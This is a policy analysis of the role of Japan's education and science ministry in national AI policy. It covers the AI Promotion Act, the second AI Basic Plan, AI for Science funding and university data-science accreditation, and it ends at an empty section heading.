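# Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT) in national AI policy

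## Who makes AI policy in Japan and where MEXT fits

Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) oversees the country's schools, its universities and much of its public research. It is one of several ministries that carry out, but do not direct, national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters has been the formal centre of that policy since September 2025. The Prime Minister heads it, all cabinet ministers are members, and the Cabinet Office does its staff work. Within AI policy, MEXT focuses on research and education. Its clearest leading role is in AI for Science, the government's name for using AI throughout scientific research.

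### Four bodies and their territories

MEXT decides what schools teach, funds universities and oversees research bodies such as RIKEN, a large national institute whose AI centre concentrates on theory. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) deals with companies and industrial policy. Its research institute, AIST, has an AI centre that passes results on to firms. METI also runs the IT Passport, a state examination in basic computing knowledge.

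The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) oversees telecommunications networks and handles central government's dealings with municipalities. Its institute, NICT, specialises in language and speech technology. The Cabinet Office sits under the Prime Minister and coordinates policy across ministries. Its influence comes from writing the strategies and convening the ministries that must carry them out, since it has no school system or industry of its own to oversee.

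Ministries' responsibilities overlap, for example in schools policy. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2019), the national strategy known in English as AI Strategy 2019, lists the ministries responsible for each measure. MEXT alone was to prepare teaching methods for "Information I", a high-school computing subject due to become compulsory in 2022. METI was to revise the IT Passport to match that subject. MEXT, METI, MIC and the IT office of the Cabinet Secretariat, the Prime Minister's staff office, which is separate from the Cabinet Office, were all responsible for guidelines on buying school computers and networks.

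### From a shared secretariat to the Cabinet Office, 2017–2023

MEXT once had a more central role in AI policy than it does now. Japan's first AI technology strategy came out in March 2017, on the instructions of Prime Minister Shinzo Abe. MIC, MEXT and METI together formed the secretariat of the council that wrote it. Each ministry had a research institute, and the strategy built its research projects around those institutes' AI centres.

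In December 2017, nine months after the strategy came out, the government added the Cabinet Office and the health, agriculture and land ministries to the secretariat, so MEXT went from one of three members to one of seven. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能技術戦略実行計画* (2018), the action plan that followed in August, says the government wanted stronger central direction for the whole effort. Officials also admitted in the plan that Japan trailed the United States and China in research papers, business adoption, training, data sharing and support for start-ups. They called the plan provisional and promised a fuller one.

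The scholar Ichikawa gives a harsher account of those years in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, published in June 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Ichikawa writes that the execution of the 2017 strategy went "somewhat astray" because the government's frameworks were inconsistent. The government responded with a new advisory body and a second strategy.

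That second strategy, AI Strategy 2019, suited MEXT very well on paper because it put education reform and research first. MEXT's label appears on 112 of the 217 measures in the main text. These include 90 of the 103 measures on education and research, but only 22 of the 114 on industry, data, digital government and ethics.

MEXT gained a long list of tasks but was no longer joint host, and authority over this work lay outside the ministry. A council of ministers, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, adopted the strategy on 11 June 2019. The Cabinet Office's text required the AI centres of RIKEN, AIST and NICT to align their goals and organisation with the strategy, through a structure built around a new AI strategy implementation council. AIST, METI's institute, was assigned to run the office of a national AI research network that universities were to join.

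Two revisions then moved the emphasis away from it. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略 2021*, dated 11 June 2021, was mainly a follow-up. Officials reported progress rates of about 87 per cent in 2020 and 90 per cent in 2021, but conceded that people could not yet feel the effects. They added a goal on pandemics and large disasters and announced that the next strategy would concentrate on using AI in society.

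The government kept that promise in its next strategy. The Cabinet Office's draft, *ＡＩ戦略 2022（案）* (2022), puts crisis response and deployment ahead of a last part on "steady efforts", and the Cabinet Office's summary for ministers, *ＡＩ戦略2022（案）概要* (2022), places education reform and research in that last part. The draft's explanation is flattering to MEXT: AI and data science had entered schools and company training widely, so the 2019 aims were on their way to being met. Talent is still the first strategic goal in the final summary, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略2022の概要* (2022), but the new targets were for deployment, where MEXT had a much smaller role.

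Records of that revision also show that MEXT had become an ordinary participant. The Cabinet Office's *第１１回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録* (2022), the minutes of the ministers' council for 22 April, lists the Chief Cabinet Secretary as chair, the science and technology minister as his stand-in, and MEXT's minister among the general members. A Cabinet Office attendance list for a meeting of the panel that drafted the strategy shows that the Cabinet Office supplied the secretariat and MEXT was one of nine ministries and agencies present.

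After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, the agenda turned to risk. In May 2023 the Cabinet Office set up the AI Strategy Council, an expert advisory body, which soon published a provisional list of issues that dealt mainly with the dangers of generative AI. By CSIS's account, the council instructed MIC and METI in June 2023 to merge and update their existing AI guidelines. This led to the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024. The two ministries were a natural choice because MIC had published guidelines in 2017 and 2019, and METI had then taken the lead on AI governance. MEXT had no comparable guidance for firms, so the turn to risk was enough to sideline it.

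### The AI Promotion Act as machinery

Until 2025, all these bodies were based on government decisions, but the AI Promotion Act gave the next one a basis in statute. The Act is what Japanese lawyers call a basic law, which sets out principles, duties and an organisation and leaves specific measures to later plans. Article 7 says businesses that use AI "must cooperate" with government measures, but the Act has no penalty provisions, so it imposes no sanction on those that refuse. Under Article 16, the government analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, then offers guidance, advice or information.

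The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on promulgation, 4 June 2025, according to the text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). CSIS incorrectly gives 28 May as the effective date. Chapters III and IV, which cover the plan and the Headquarters, were to take effect within three months, on a date set by Cabinet Order. They came into force on 1 September 2025, which the Cabinet Office's slide deck on the state of AI policy, *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), gives as the date of full effect.

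Articles 19 to 28 set up the Headquarters, which the Prime Minister chairs. The Chief Cabinet Secretary and the Minister for Artificial Intelligence Strategy are deputy chairs, and every other minister is a member. The Headquarters drafts and promotes the national AI plan and coordinates important measures across government. Under Article 25 it can ask ministries, local governments and incorporated administrative agencies for materials, explanations and other help. RIKEN, MEXT's best-known institute, is an incorporated administrative agency, so the Headquarters can ask it for help directly.

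Under Article 18, the Headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, and the Prime Minister seeks a cabinet decision on the draft and then publishes the plan without delay. Any change goes through the same steps. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026. Officials intend to revise the plan every year in principle.

Article 26 assigns the Headquarters' affairs to the Cabinet Office, and a supplementary provision amends the Cabinet Office's founding law to add basic AI policy to its duties. There is no matching addition for MEXT. Yet four of the seven articles on basic measures concern areas MEXT already handles: research (Article 11), shared computing facilities and data (12), skilled people (14) and public education (15). Each of these articles gives the duty to "the national government", and when ministers write the plan, they decide which ministry acts.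 Article 6 requires the government to respect researchers' independence when its measures involve universities.

On 12 September 2025 the Headquarters added two bodies beneath itself. One is a council of bureau chiefs from every ministry, under the AI minister, with a meeting of section chiefs below it. The other is a panel of 16 experts that the Cabinet Office draws from industry, academia and elsewhere. MEXT, like every other ministry, therefore has a place among the ministers and at both levels of officials, a more secure position than any it had under the AI Strategy Council.

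### MEXT's share of the second Basic Plan

The value of the seats depends on the tasks that result from them. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) names the responsible ministries after each measure, so this can be assessed. Where several ministries share a measure, a double circle usually marks the lead ministry, which coordinates the others.

The plan has 80 measures, including two repeats. The table counts a ministry only where its own name appears. It does not count references to "relevant ministries and agencies", "all ministries and agencies", or the Agency for Cultural Affairs, a body attached to MEXT that handles copyright.

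| Part of the plan | Measures | MEXT | METI | MIC | Cabinet Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 18 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Development | 26 | 14 | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Governance | 17 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Society and talent | 19 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 19 |
| **Total** | **80** | **25** | **43** | **24** | **51** |
| As lead ministry | | 3 | 4 | 4 | 43 |
| As sole ministry | | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

MEXT has a named role in just under a third of the plan's measures, about as many as MIC and far fewer than METI. More than half of those measures concern development, which covers computing, data, models and research. No ministry leads much of the plan. The Cabinet Office coordinates 43 measures, and MEXT is a supporting ministry for 13 of them.

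The six measures that MEXT leads or holds alone are a fair description of what the rest of the government trusts it with:

- support for scientists who use AI in their research (sole)
- the successor to the supercomputer Fugaku and other shared computing (sole)
- staged, continuing support for promising AI-driven research (sole)
- research data and access to AI services in laboratories (lead)
- the AI for Science programme (lead)
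- education suited to an age of AI, including the liberal arts (lead)

Five of the six are about science. The Cabinet Office leads the measure on safe AI use in school teaching, teacher training and information literacy in primary and secondary schools, with support from MEXT and MIC, even though schools are MEXT's oldest responsibility. The Cabinet Office also leads the measures on research and development talent and on retraining workers.

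MEXT has four entries under governance and leads none of them. They cover cyber defence, technology for recognising AI-generated content, the protection of young users, and cooperation with developing countries on AI industries. MEXT is one of twelve bodies listed for cyber defence.

The figure of 25 is a minimum. Another 27 measures involve "relevant" or "all" ministries without naming MEXT, and some of them must include it. One, for example, covers the introduction of AI in several fields, including education. Adding all 27, plus the single measure that names the Agency for Cultural Affairs, would bring MEXT's total to 53 of 80. This range makes it risky to conclude that MEXT's share has fallen from just over half in 2019. Comparing the documents' subjects is safer. Education and research accounted for nearly half of the measures in 2019, whereas the 2026 plan opens with deployment, where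 only one measure names MEXT. The count also gives a national supercomputer and a small survey equal weight, so it measures breadth of involvement but not money.

### Who has the expertise

In the CSIS paper, Ichikawa attributes the frequent rewriting of AI strategy to thin staffing. Only MIC and METI have any expertise in AI technology, Ichikawa writes, and even theirs is limited. The Cabinet Office has to draft strategy for the whole government, but it relies on officials on short transfers, mostly from those two ministries. Few specialists enter from outside because Japanese civil servants in principle stay for life. Ichikawa also fears that the new Headquarters will create further vertical divisions and split authority within the cabinet.

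If this is right, MEXT is at a disadvantage because it has few specialists of its own and few of its people work on the plans at the Cabinet Office.

Taken literally, though, the claim about expertise is too strong. MEXT's remit covers the universities and RIKEN's AI centre, which the 2019 strategy gave the aim of leading the world in new AI techniques based on theory. Ichikawa later made the narrower claim that few officials know AI technology, apart from some in MIC and METI. This is easier to defend, because a ministry can oversee excellent laboratories and still have hardly anyone in its headquarters who can judge a technical proposal.

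The institutes' knowledge matters here only if it reaches the people drafting policy. The Cabinet Office's attendance list for a meeting of the 2022 strategy panel offers a little evidence on this. MEXT sent one official, the counsellor for information in its research promotion bureau, while METI sent three. Of the four panel members present, one came from a national research institute, MIC's NICT. Nobody came from RIKEN or a university. This is a single meeting, but it fits Ichikawa's picture better than the idea that MEXT's laboratories give the ministry a strong voice. The claim about borrowed staff still rests on Ichikawa's word, because the list gives the secretariat officials' current posts but not the ministries they came from.

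The situation has since changed somewhat. The Cabinet Office's slides of July 2026 list RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics among the bodies linked to the Japan AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI systems. This gives MEXT-affiliated researchers a route into government work that does not depend on MEXT's officials. In the second Basic Plan, the government also promises to strengthen the Headquarters' secretariat, which comes close to admitting that the secretariat was too weak.

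The worry about fragmentation has held up so far. The July 2026 plan provides for an AI and Digital Reform Promotion Team to coordinate across ministries. The Cabinet Office's text places the team in the Cabinet Secretariat, while the Headquarters' own secretariat is in the Cabinet Office. The government was therefore adding a second coordinator, in a different central body, less than a year after the Headquarters began work. The team could also be the remedy Ichikawa asked for, since the paper calls for a framework for planning across sectors and the team is meant to join AI policy to digital reform. Its effect on fragmentation will depend on whether it can settle disputes between the existing bodies, and the plan gives it only the task of coordinating.

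That measure, which covers the review of laws and guidelines and the government's own use of AI, does not name MEXT but includes it under "relevant ministries". In late November, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) that the government would write its AI ambitions into the country's three main national security documents, opening another channel for AI policy. The outline promises concentrated investment in automated driving and physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). The Cabinet Office leads the Basic Plan's main research measures in both fields. MEXT has a supporting role on physical AI but is not listed for automated driving.

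## Research: institutes, computing and AI for Science

MEXT funds universities, RIKEN and the country's largest scientific computers, so it can contribute most to AI policy through research. It has always shared this field with METI and MIC, which have their own AI laboratories, and since 2019 the government has repeatedly tried to get the three ministries' laboratories to work together.

### Three centres and a network

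AI Strategy 2019 built its research plan around the three ministries' existing AI centres: RIKEN's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP), AIST's Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC) and NICT's centres, which study the brain, language and speech. The national network run from AIST was to connect these centres with universities and other institutes.

The network was set up because AI research was scattered. Three centres reported to three different ministries, and most academic AI researchers worked at none of them. In the 2021 revision, the Cabinet Office wanted the core centres to specify the fields in which they would do the world's best research and how they would attract people from abroad. However, each centre still reported to its own ministry, so the network could coordinate research but had no power to redirect a centre's money.

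The high progress rates in the 2020 and 2021 follow-ups covered the whole strategy and mainly showed that measures were on schedule. Officials had so far seen little effect in some areas, including research. They also cited two families of language models developed outside Japan's network, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT, as major breakthroughs of the period.

### What the Act and the Basic Plan ask for

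The AI Promotion Act covers research in general terms. Under Article 6, universities and research institutes must make efforts to pursue AI research, spread the results, train specialists and cooperate with government measures. The government also has a duty to respect researchers' independence.

Article 11 covers research from basic science through to practical use, including the transfer of results out of the institutes. Article 12 requires the state to build up large computing, communications and storage facilities, as well as data sets, and to open them to research institutes and businesses. Both articles cover work that falls partly to MEXT and partly to METI. Ministers divided this work between the two ministries, measure by measure, in the second AI Basic Plan.

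MEXT alone is responsible for research supercomputing. The plan calls for a successor to Fugaku, the flagship machine that RIKEN runs in Kobe, and for more capacity in the High Performance Computing Infrastructure (HPCI), the scheme through which researchers share Fugaku and university machines. In August 2025 RIKEN announced that Fujitsu and the American chip maker Nvidia would help design the successor, FugakuNEXT, which it expected to start running in about 2030.

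MEXT invited university centres to bid for money to expand shared computing for scientists who use AI, and chose those at Hokkaido, Tsukuba, Tokyo and Kyushu. Kyushu University's *「AI for Scienceに不可欠な計算資源の戦略的増強」事業の採択および4大学による覚書締結について* (2026) reports that the four universities signed a memorandum on 8 June 2026. They agreed to improve their clusters of GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run, and to share what they learn about installing and operating them. RIKEN also has a new supercomputer, 理究 (Rikyu), which was approaching full operation in October, according to INTERNET Watch's *新スパコン「理究」が本格稼働へ。「ROQUO」で量子HPC連携も加速* (2026).

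MEXT leads on research data, with support from the Cabinet Office, under an "open and closed strategy", which means deciding which data to publish and which to hold back. The same measure covers the use of commercial AI services in laboratories, where researchers need quick access to computing time, standard terms of use and simpler contracts.

MEXT leads little of the work that turns research into products. METI coordinates work on advanced AI chips, with support from MEXT and MIC. The Cabinet Office leads on improving AI models, on platforms for testing them and on physical AI, and MEXT supports all three. METI alone is responsible for expanding domestic production across the AI supply chain and for the foundation models (large general-purpose models) that will control energy-efficient machines.

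The division of responsibilities between MEXT and other ministries is unclear in places. The Cabinet Office lists only the health ministry for drug-discovery AI, yet MEXT is funding a biological model that should speed up drug design. MEXT's most expensive research target concerns new materials, but the plan's measure on AI in the materials industry names the Cabinet Office, METI and the land ministry, and could include MEXT only under "relevant ministries". MEXT's scientists may therefore invent a material or method that other ministries are responsible for bringing to market.

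### AI for Science, from policy to projects

AI for Science is the best test of what MEXT can do when it leads. In its call for small grants, MEXT (2026) gives foreign competition as a reason to move quickly, citing the European Union's October 2025 strategy on AI in science and the United States' Genesis Mission, which followed in November. Japan's first AI Basic Plan, from December 2025, described AI for Science as one of the fields where the country could win.

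MEXT adopted its own basic strategic policy on AI for Science on 31 March 2026. The overview, *AI for Science の推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針* (2026), sets a period of intensive reform from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2030 (Japan's fiscal year starts in April). It aims to cut research and development time in important technologies to a tenth. In later slides, MEXT groups the work under people, computing and data, and sets a target of third place in the world in fiscal 2035 for AI-related papers among the most-cited 10 per cent.

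There are nearer targets too. Within three years MEXT wants:

- an AI-driven laboratory system with the potential to develop new materials ten times faster
- a foundation model for designing biological products efficiently
- AI agents that can generate data at large research facilities, test hypotheses and automate experiments

A system with the "potential" to speed up materials development tenfold could meet the target even if no one had developed a material ten times faster.

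MEXT had money for the research programme before most of the planning was done. *文部科学省事前評価書* (2026), MEXT's advance evaluation of the programme, lists 37 billion yen from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, to last until fiscal 2028. MEXT adopted its policy on 31 March 2026, the last day of fiscal 2025. The call for the main projects opened on 12 May and closed on 30 June, two weeks before the cabinet adopted the second Basic Plan. In that plan, ministers cite MEXT's policy by name and tell MEXT to carry it out with METI's support, so the national plan endorsed a policy that MEXT had written and already begun to carry out.

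SPReAD, one of the programme's two schemes, gives small grants for early ideas and has 5 billion yen of the programme's money, according to MEXT's *AI for Science萌芽的挑戦研究創出事業（SPReAD）第１回公募の採択結果について* (2026). It is open to every field, including the humanities and social sciences. Because AI changes so quickly, MEXT wanted fast reviews and quick access to computing, as well as advice for researchers who know little about AI. MEXT's *学術分科会（第99回） 配付資料* (2026), the papers for a later advisory committee meeting on 30 November, include a separate policy direction on AI for Science in the humanities.

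ARiSE (AI to Redesign Scientific Exploration) is the flagship program. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public body that funds research, runs it for MEXT. Some projects must pursue the three-year targets. Others can come from any field and are meant to bring in strong foreign partners or combine disciplines. Every project needs two leaders, an AI specialist and a specialist in the research field, who must start from a shared question. JST says in the call that AI is good at finding patterns in large datasets, while researchers must choose the questions and judge whether the patterns are valid. Nobody can lead a SPReAD project and an ARiSE project at the same time.

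The reviewers read the proposals, interviewed selected applicants, and assessed both the AI and the science. JST's rules also allowed outside experts to check whether an applicant's plan for using RIKEN's or other computers was reasonable. Sadao Kurohashi of the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo, oversaw the projects tied to targets. On 29 September 2026, JST announced that it had selected 31 projects from 203 applications (JST, *AI for Science革新的研究推進事業（ARiSE）新規採択課題の決定について*, 2026). The table compares these results with the project sizes that MEXT (2026) planned in May.

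| Type of project | Planned size of each (yen) | Applications | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, target 1-1 | about 3 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Materials, target 1-2 | about 3 billion | 3 | 1 |
| Materials, target 1-3 | about 1 billion | 22 | 4 |
| Biology, target 2 | about 2 billion | 35 | 4 |
| Large facilities, target 3 | about 2 billion | 9 | 2 |
| International and cross-field | about 0.2 billion | 133 | 19 |
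| **Total** | | **203** | **31** |

About 15 per cent of applications succeeded, which is competitive overall. But the two largest awards drew only four applications between them, perhaps because few teams in Japan could run projects of that size. One of the two, worth about 3 billion yen, had a single bidder, so the reviewers had no rival proposal to compare it with.

At the planned sizes, the 31 projects would cost about 25.8 billion yen. Roughly 22 billion yen, or 85 per cent, would go to the 12 projects that serve MEXT's targets. The other 19, whose researchers had a much freer choice of subject, would share under 4 billion. A ministry can use funding like this to steer research without giving universities orders. The arrangement is compatible with Article 6, since nobody has to apply and SPReAD supports open-ended work.

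Education and science minister Yoshihiro Seki gave three examples of the winners at a press conference, which 先端教育オンライン's *【9月29日関芳弘文部科学大臣会見要旨】AI研究の新事業で31件採択* (2026) summarises. One team will build an AI platform for materials research, aiming for the tenfold increase in speed. Another will combine genome data from all kinds of living things in a "genome language model", for uses including drug development. A third wants to automate measurement and analysis at Japan's 11 synchrotron facilities, which use intense beams of light to examine matter.

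None of this is a scientific result yet. MEXT planned for research to begin in October 2026 or later, and funding runs to the end of fiscal 2028, so the teams have at most two and a half years. The advance evaluation uses weak measures of success. MEXT lists the number of researchers it supports as an outcome, although that only shows that it spent the money, and it counts papers and presentations as outputs. None of these measures would show whether a laboratory had become ten times faster.

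### Trustworthy generative AI

In its AI for Science policy, MEXT lists the pursuit of trustworthy AI among six problems that Japan must address. Its main contribution is funding a centre for large language models, which the NII opened in April 2024 to study how to make such models transparent and reliable. In December 2024 the centre released a model with about 172 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training. It also published the training data, which most developers keep secret, so outsiders can look there for the source of the model's errors or biases.

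Researchers linked to the centre also wrote AnswerCarefully, a set of 1,800 sensitive questions with reference answers suited to Japanese society. Training a Japanese model on it made the model's answers safer without making them less useful in general. This practical safety research deals with harmful or inappropriate answers and does not cover the risks of AI agents that act on their own.

Even with the centre, MEXT shares control of the subject with other parts of government. METI supported the computing for an early part of the large model's training, and a MEXT subsidy paid for later work. In the second Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office leads on trustworthy models that reflect Japanese culture, and MIC leads on technology for recognising AI-generated content, with MEXT supporting both. MEXT's researchers supply knowledge and open models, and other bodies decide how the government will use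 them.

### The money

On 30 June 2026, METI chose Noetra, a new company led by the telecoms and investment group SoftBank, to develop AI in Japan. TechNews' *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026) reports support of about 390 billion yen for fiscal 2026. That is more than ten times what MEXT has for its whole AI for Science research programme until fiscal 2028.

The government is putting far more new money into a domestic AI industry than into scientists' use of AI. The comparison is a fair guide to its priorities, although a large commercial model costs more to build than most scientific projects, and MEXT's 37 billion yen excludes supercomputers and the ordinary budgets of universities and RIKEN.

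Requests for fiscal 2027 would raise both ministries' spending. They are bids and not approved budgets.

| Ministry | Item | Yen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEXT | AI for Science research programme, to fiscal 2028 | 37 billion | Fiscal 2025 supplementary budget |
| METI | Support for Noetra | about 390 billion | Announced for fiscal 2026 |
| MEXT | New research infrastructure for AI for Science | 66.3 billion | Proposed in August 2026 |
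| METI | Investment category for AI, semiconductors and other sectors | 4.53 trillion | Fiscal 2027 request |

MEXT's new budget item follows directly from the Basic Plan's instruction to the ministry to "build next-generation research infrastructure" for AI-driven science. An advance evaluation dated August 2026, when ministries prepare their budget requests, puts the project's budget at 66.298 billion yen, nearly 80 per cent more than that of the existing research programme. Seki said in September that the ministry had also requested more money for SPReAD and ARiSE.

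METI requested 5.70 trillion yen in all, according to Xinhua's *Japan's FY2027 budget requests hit record 915 bln USD amid fiscal health* (2026). Almost four-fifths of this falls in a new investment category that has no ceiling. According to the Defence Ministry's budget request, the government created the category, separate from ordinary spending, so that ministries could fund domestic investment more predictably. Ministries requested about 12 trillion yen under it, with METI accounting for more than a third.

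METI's 4.53 trillion yen and MEXT's 66.3 billion yen are not meaningfully comparable, because METI's figure covers semiconductors and other sectors as well as AI, while MEXT's is for a single project. MEXT also supports some AI research through funding that is not labelled as AI. Seki spoke of large increases in competitive research grants and in national universities' operating grants, both of which can pay for work on AI. *노벨상 또 나오겠네”…日, 기초과학 예산 74% 증액 ‘승부수’* (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제 미주판, puts Japan's science and technology budget for the coming year at a record of nearly 11 trillion yen and reports a 74 per cent rise for basic science. At that stage these too were budget requests.

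The cabinet expects to settle the draft budget by the end of December 2026, and the government wants the Diet to pass it by the end of March. The finance ministry has reason to cut the requests, since they total 143 trillion yen and this year's initial budget was 122 trillion.

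## Talent: from school literacy to top researchers

AI Strategy 2019 set annual targets for schools and universities to reach by 2025. Its first goal was for Japan to train more people per capita for the age of AI than any other country. Japan's Cabinet Office described mathematics, data science and AI as the "reading, writing and abacus" of a digital society, which everyone should learn. It set smaller targets for the number of people who would apply AI in their own field or advance the technology.

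| Tier | Target per year | What people were to learn | Main ministries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, schools | 1,000,000 (all high-school leavers) | Basic mathematics, science and computing, and solving practical problems | MEXT, with METI and MIC |
| Literacy, higher education | 500,000 (all graduates) | Beginner-level mathematics, data science and AI | MEXT, METI, Cabinet Office |
| Applied | 250,000 | Using data science and AI in their own subject | MEXT, with METI and the Cabinet Office |
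| Expert | 2,000 | Creating innovations with AI, at an international level | MEXT and METI |
| Top level | 100 (among the 2,000) | The same, among the world's best | MEXT and METI |

Higher education here includes technical colleges, which students enter at about 15. MEXT, METI and the health and labour ministry also had a joint target of a million working adults a year.

The literacy targets equal the size of a year group. For the applied tier, officials took the roughly 160,000 students a year in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine and added about 30 per cent of the 370,000 in the humanities and social sciences, which gives about 270,000, slightly more than the target. The targets for the top two tiers have a much weaker basis. Officials chose 2,000 experts with reference to Japan's 6,000 or so companies with capital of at least 1 billion yen, and 100 top people with reference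 to its 500 or so industries. They did not explain the ratios, so these two targets are a poor guide to how many researchers the country needs.

MEXT had most of the policy tools. It alone could steer operating grants and private-university subsidies towards institutions that taught the subject, and it alone was to develop data science programmes for graduate students and people with doctorates. METI worked mostly outside the classroom, on tasks such as examinations, courses for adults and a scheme for gifted young programmers.

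In schools, MEXT pursues the literacy goal through the curriculum and advice to teachers. "Information I", the compulsory high-school computing subject, joined the national university entrance test in January 2025. In its guidelines on generative AI, issued in 2023 and revised in December 2024, MEXT advises schools to teach pupils how the technology works and to leave final judgements to people. The next national curriculum, which reached draft form in August 2026, will affect how much of this every pupil has to learn. Official reviews help little in judging the results so far. In its status report for March 2022, the Cabinet Office marked the promotion of teaching materials on statistics and linear algebra as "on schedule" because prefectural education officials had heard about them at a briefing, without requiring evidence that pupils knew more statistics.

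### How a university course gets accredited

For universities, the main tool is a national accreditation scheme. The 2019 strategy assigned its design jointly to the Cabinet Office's science council, MEXT and METI, but MEXT runs it and the education minister grants the accreditation. The literacy level opened in fiscal 2021 and the applied level in fiscal 2022. The minister accredits programmes, which are sets of ordinary courses that count towards a degree, not the students who take them.

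A consortium of universities writes the model curricula. The literacy curriculum covers how AI is changing society, where people use data, examples from industry, and the limits of the technology, including ethics and privacy. Students also practise reading, explaining and handling real data. At the applied level, they learn statistics, linear algebra, calculus, algorithms and programming, then how machine learning works and how people build and run AI systems. They finish with project work.

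The consortium revised both curricula in February 2024 to cover generative AI. The subject became a requirement at the applied level. At the literacy level, the consortium recommended discussing it, but MEXT did not change the accreditation requirements.

MEXT's briefing for applicants of April 2026 describes the procedure:

1. The university starts the programme at least a year before it applies. The courses must be open to students of every faculty, although a single faculty can seek accreditation at the applied level.
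2. It builds up a record of enrolment. For a university-wide programme, this must include students from several faculties, with the humanities or social sciences among them.
3. It publishes the completion requirements, the skills students should gain and an assessment of its own teaching.
4. In spring it applies, with its syllabuses, enrolment figures and plans for attracting more students. In 2026 the window ran from 15 April to 18 May.
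5. Officials or a contractor check the papers, and a panel of outside experts reviews the programme. The 2026 panel had three academics, two people from companies and one from METI's information technology agency.
6. The minister announces the results in late August. Accreditation lasts five years, backdated to April, and each renewal lasts three.

The standard for accreditation does not look high. In the scheme's second year, the minister accredited every programme that applied, according to an education publisher's information centre (旺文社 教育情報センター, *2022年度 数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定校公表*, 2022). The panel may have become stricter since then, but the workload at the lower level is still light. Of the 46 literacy programmes that gained accreditation for the first time in MEXT's results of August 2026, 30 require only one or two credits, whereas a bachelor's degree requires at least 124. Applied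 programmes vary far more, from two credits at one private university to 32 in Hiroshima City University's information sciences faculty. Accreditation is therefore good evidence that a university teaches certain topics, but not of how deeply it teaches them.

### Places, completions and skills

Japan met both university targets on time, measured by the number of places. The table combines MEXT's latest results with two earlier official summaries, METI's *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度* (2024) and the Cabinet Office's *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度*, which covers August 2025.

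| | Literacy programmes | Literacy places a year | Applied programmes | Applied places a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 494 | 500,000 | 243 | 190,000 |
| August 2025 | 592 | 550,000 | 366 | 250,000 |
| August 2026 | 655 | 610,000 | 421 | 290,000 |
| **Target for 2025** | | **500,000** | | **250,000** |

Growth in the number of accredited data science and AI programmes is slowing. MEXT accredited 98 literacy and 132 applied programmes in 2025, according to 旺文社 教育情報センター's *2025年度 数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定校公表* (2025). In 2026 it accredited 47 literacy and 40 applied programmes.

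The number of places is a real achievement for a scheme that began only in 2021, but the target was for every graduate to have learned the basics, which officials estimated would mean 500,000 people. In a talk in January 2026, the MEXT official 今川 (2026) put university entrants in 2021 at 627,000, more than 610,000 places would cover. As of April 2026, just over half of Japan's universities, junior colleges and technical colleges (613 of 1,147) had an accredited programme at either level.

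A place also doesn't guarantee that a student will take the course. In its April briefing, MEXT was careful to describe the targets as met in terms of the "scale" of training that universities could provide. Each year it asks accredited institutions how many students enrolled and how many finished, and individual universities' figures show why the difference matters.

At the University of Fukui, 3,435 students were eligible for the literacy programme in 2024 and 408 (12 per cent) completed it, according to 福井大学's *2024年度「数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム」自己点検・評価結果* (2025). The eligible students probably span several year groups, so the share who finish before they graduate may be higher. Completion was low because most students did not sign up, and 340 of the 394 who registered for the main introductory course passed it. In engineering, none of the 2,373 students eligible for the applied programme had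 completed it.

At Okayama University, by contrast, 2,278 students enrolled in the literacy programme in fiscal 2024, slightly more than the official intake for one year, and all but 17 completed it. A national total of places counts eligible students at Fukui and Okayama equally, although those at Okayama are far more likely to have studied the subject.

Evidence on skills is thinner and less encouraging. MEXT and its education research institute ran a national survey of second-year and final-year undergraduates between October 2024 and March 2025. Of the respondents, 47 per cent said they had gained little or no knowledge of mathematics, statistics and data science at university, while 89 per cent said they had gained knowledge of their specialist subject. The survey was a trial, only about 130,000 of roughly a million students replied, and people judge their own skills badly. The survey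 also included students who had never taken an accredited course. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with near-universal literacy.

In the same talk, 今川 cited a 2025 ranking by the Swiss business school IMD that placed Japan 30th of 69 economies for digital competitiveness, but 65th for digital skills and 67th for the use of big data. These rankings are weak evidence about the university scheme because most of Japan's workers finished their education before it existed.

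A shortage of teachers may explain part of the gap. The number of universities with a data science faculty or department rose from four in fiscal 2020 to 40 in fiscal 2025, and the training consortium 統計エキスパート人材育成コンソーシアム warns of a marked shortage of specialist statistics teachers in *AI時代を支える 新たな統計エキスパート人材育成* (2026). Hisashi Takahashi, who heads Kagawa University's centre for general education, said in 数理・データサイエンス・AI教育強化拠点コンソーシアム's *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育が未来社会を拓く。* (2025) that few staff at the university, which has no faculty of pure science, knew enough mathematics to teach the new courses.

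MEXT has begun to respond. The university consortium now prioritises teaching quality over the spread of courses. Since fiscal 2026, reviewers for the "Plus" label, which marks outstanding applied programmes, have looked at whether universities use feedback from graduates and employers to improve their courses. This is closer to a test of skills, but only 28 of the 421 applied programmes have the label.

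### Researchers and the faculties that train them

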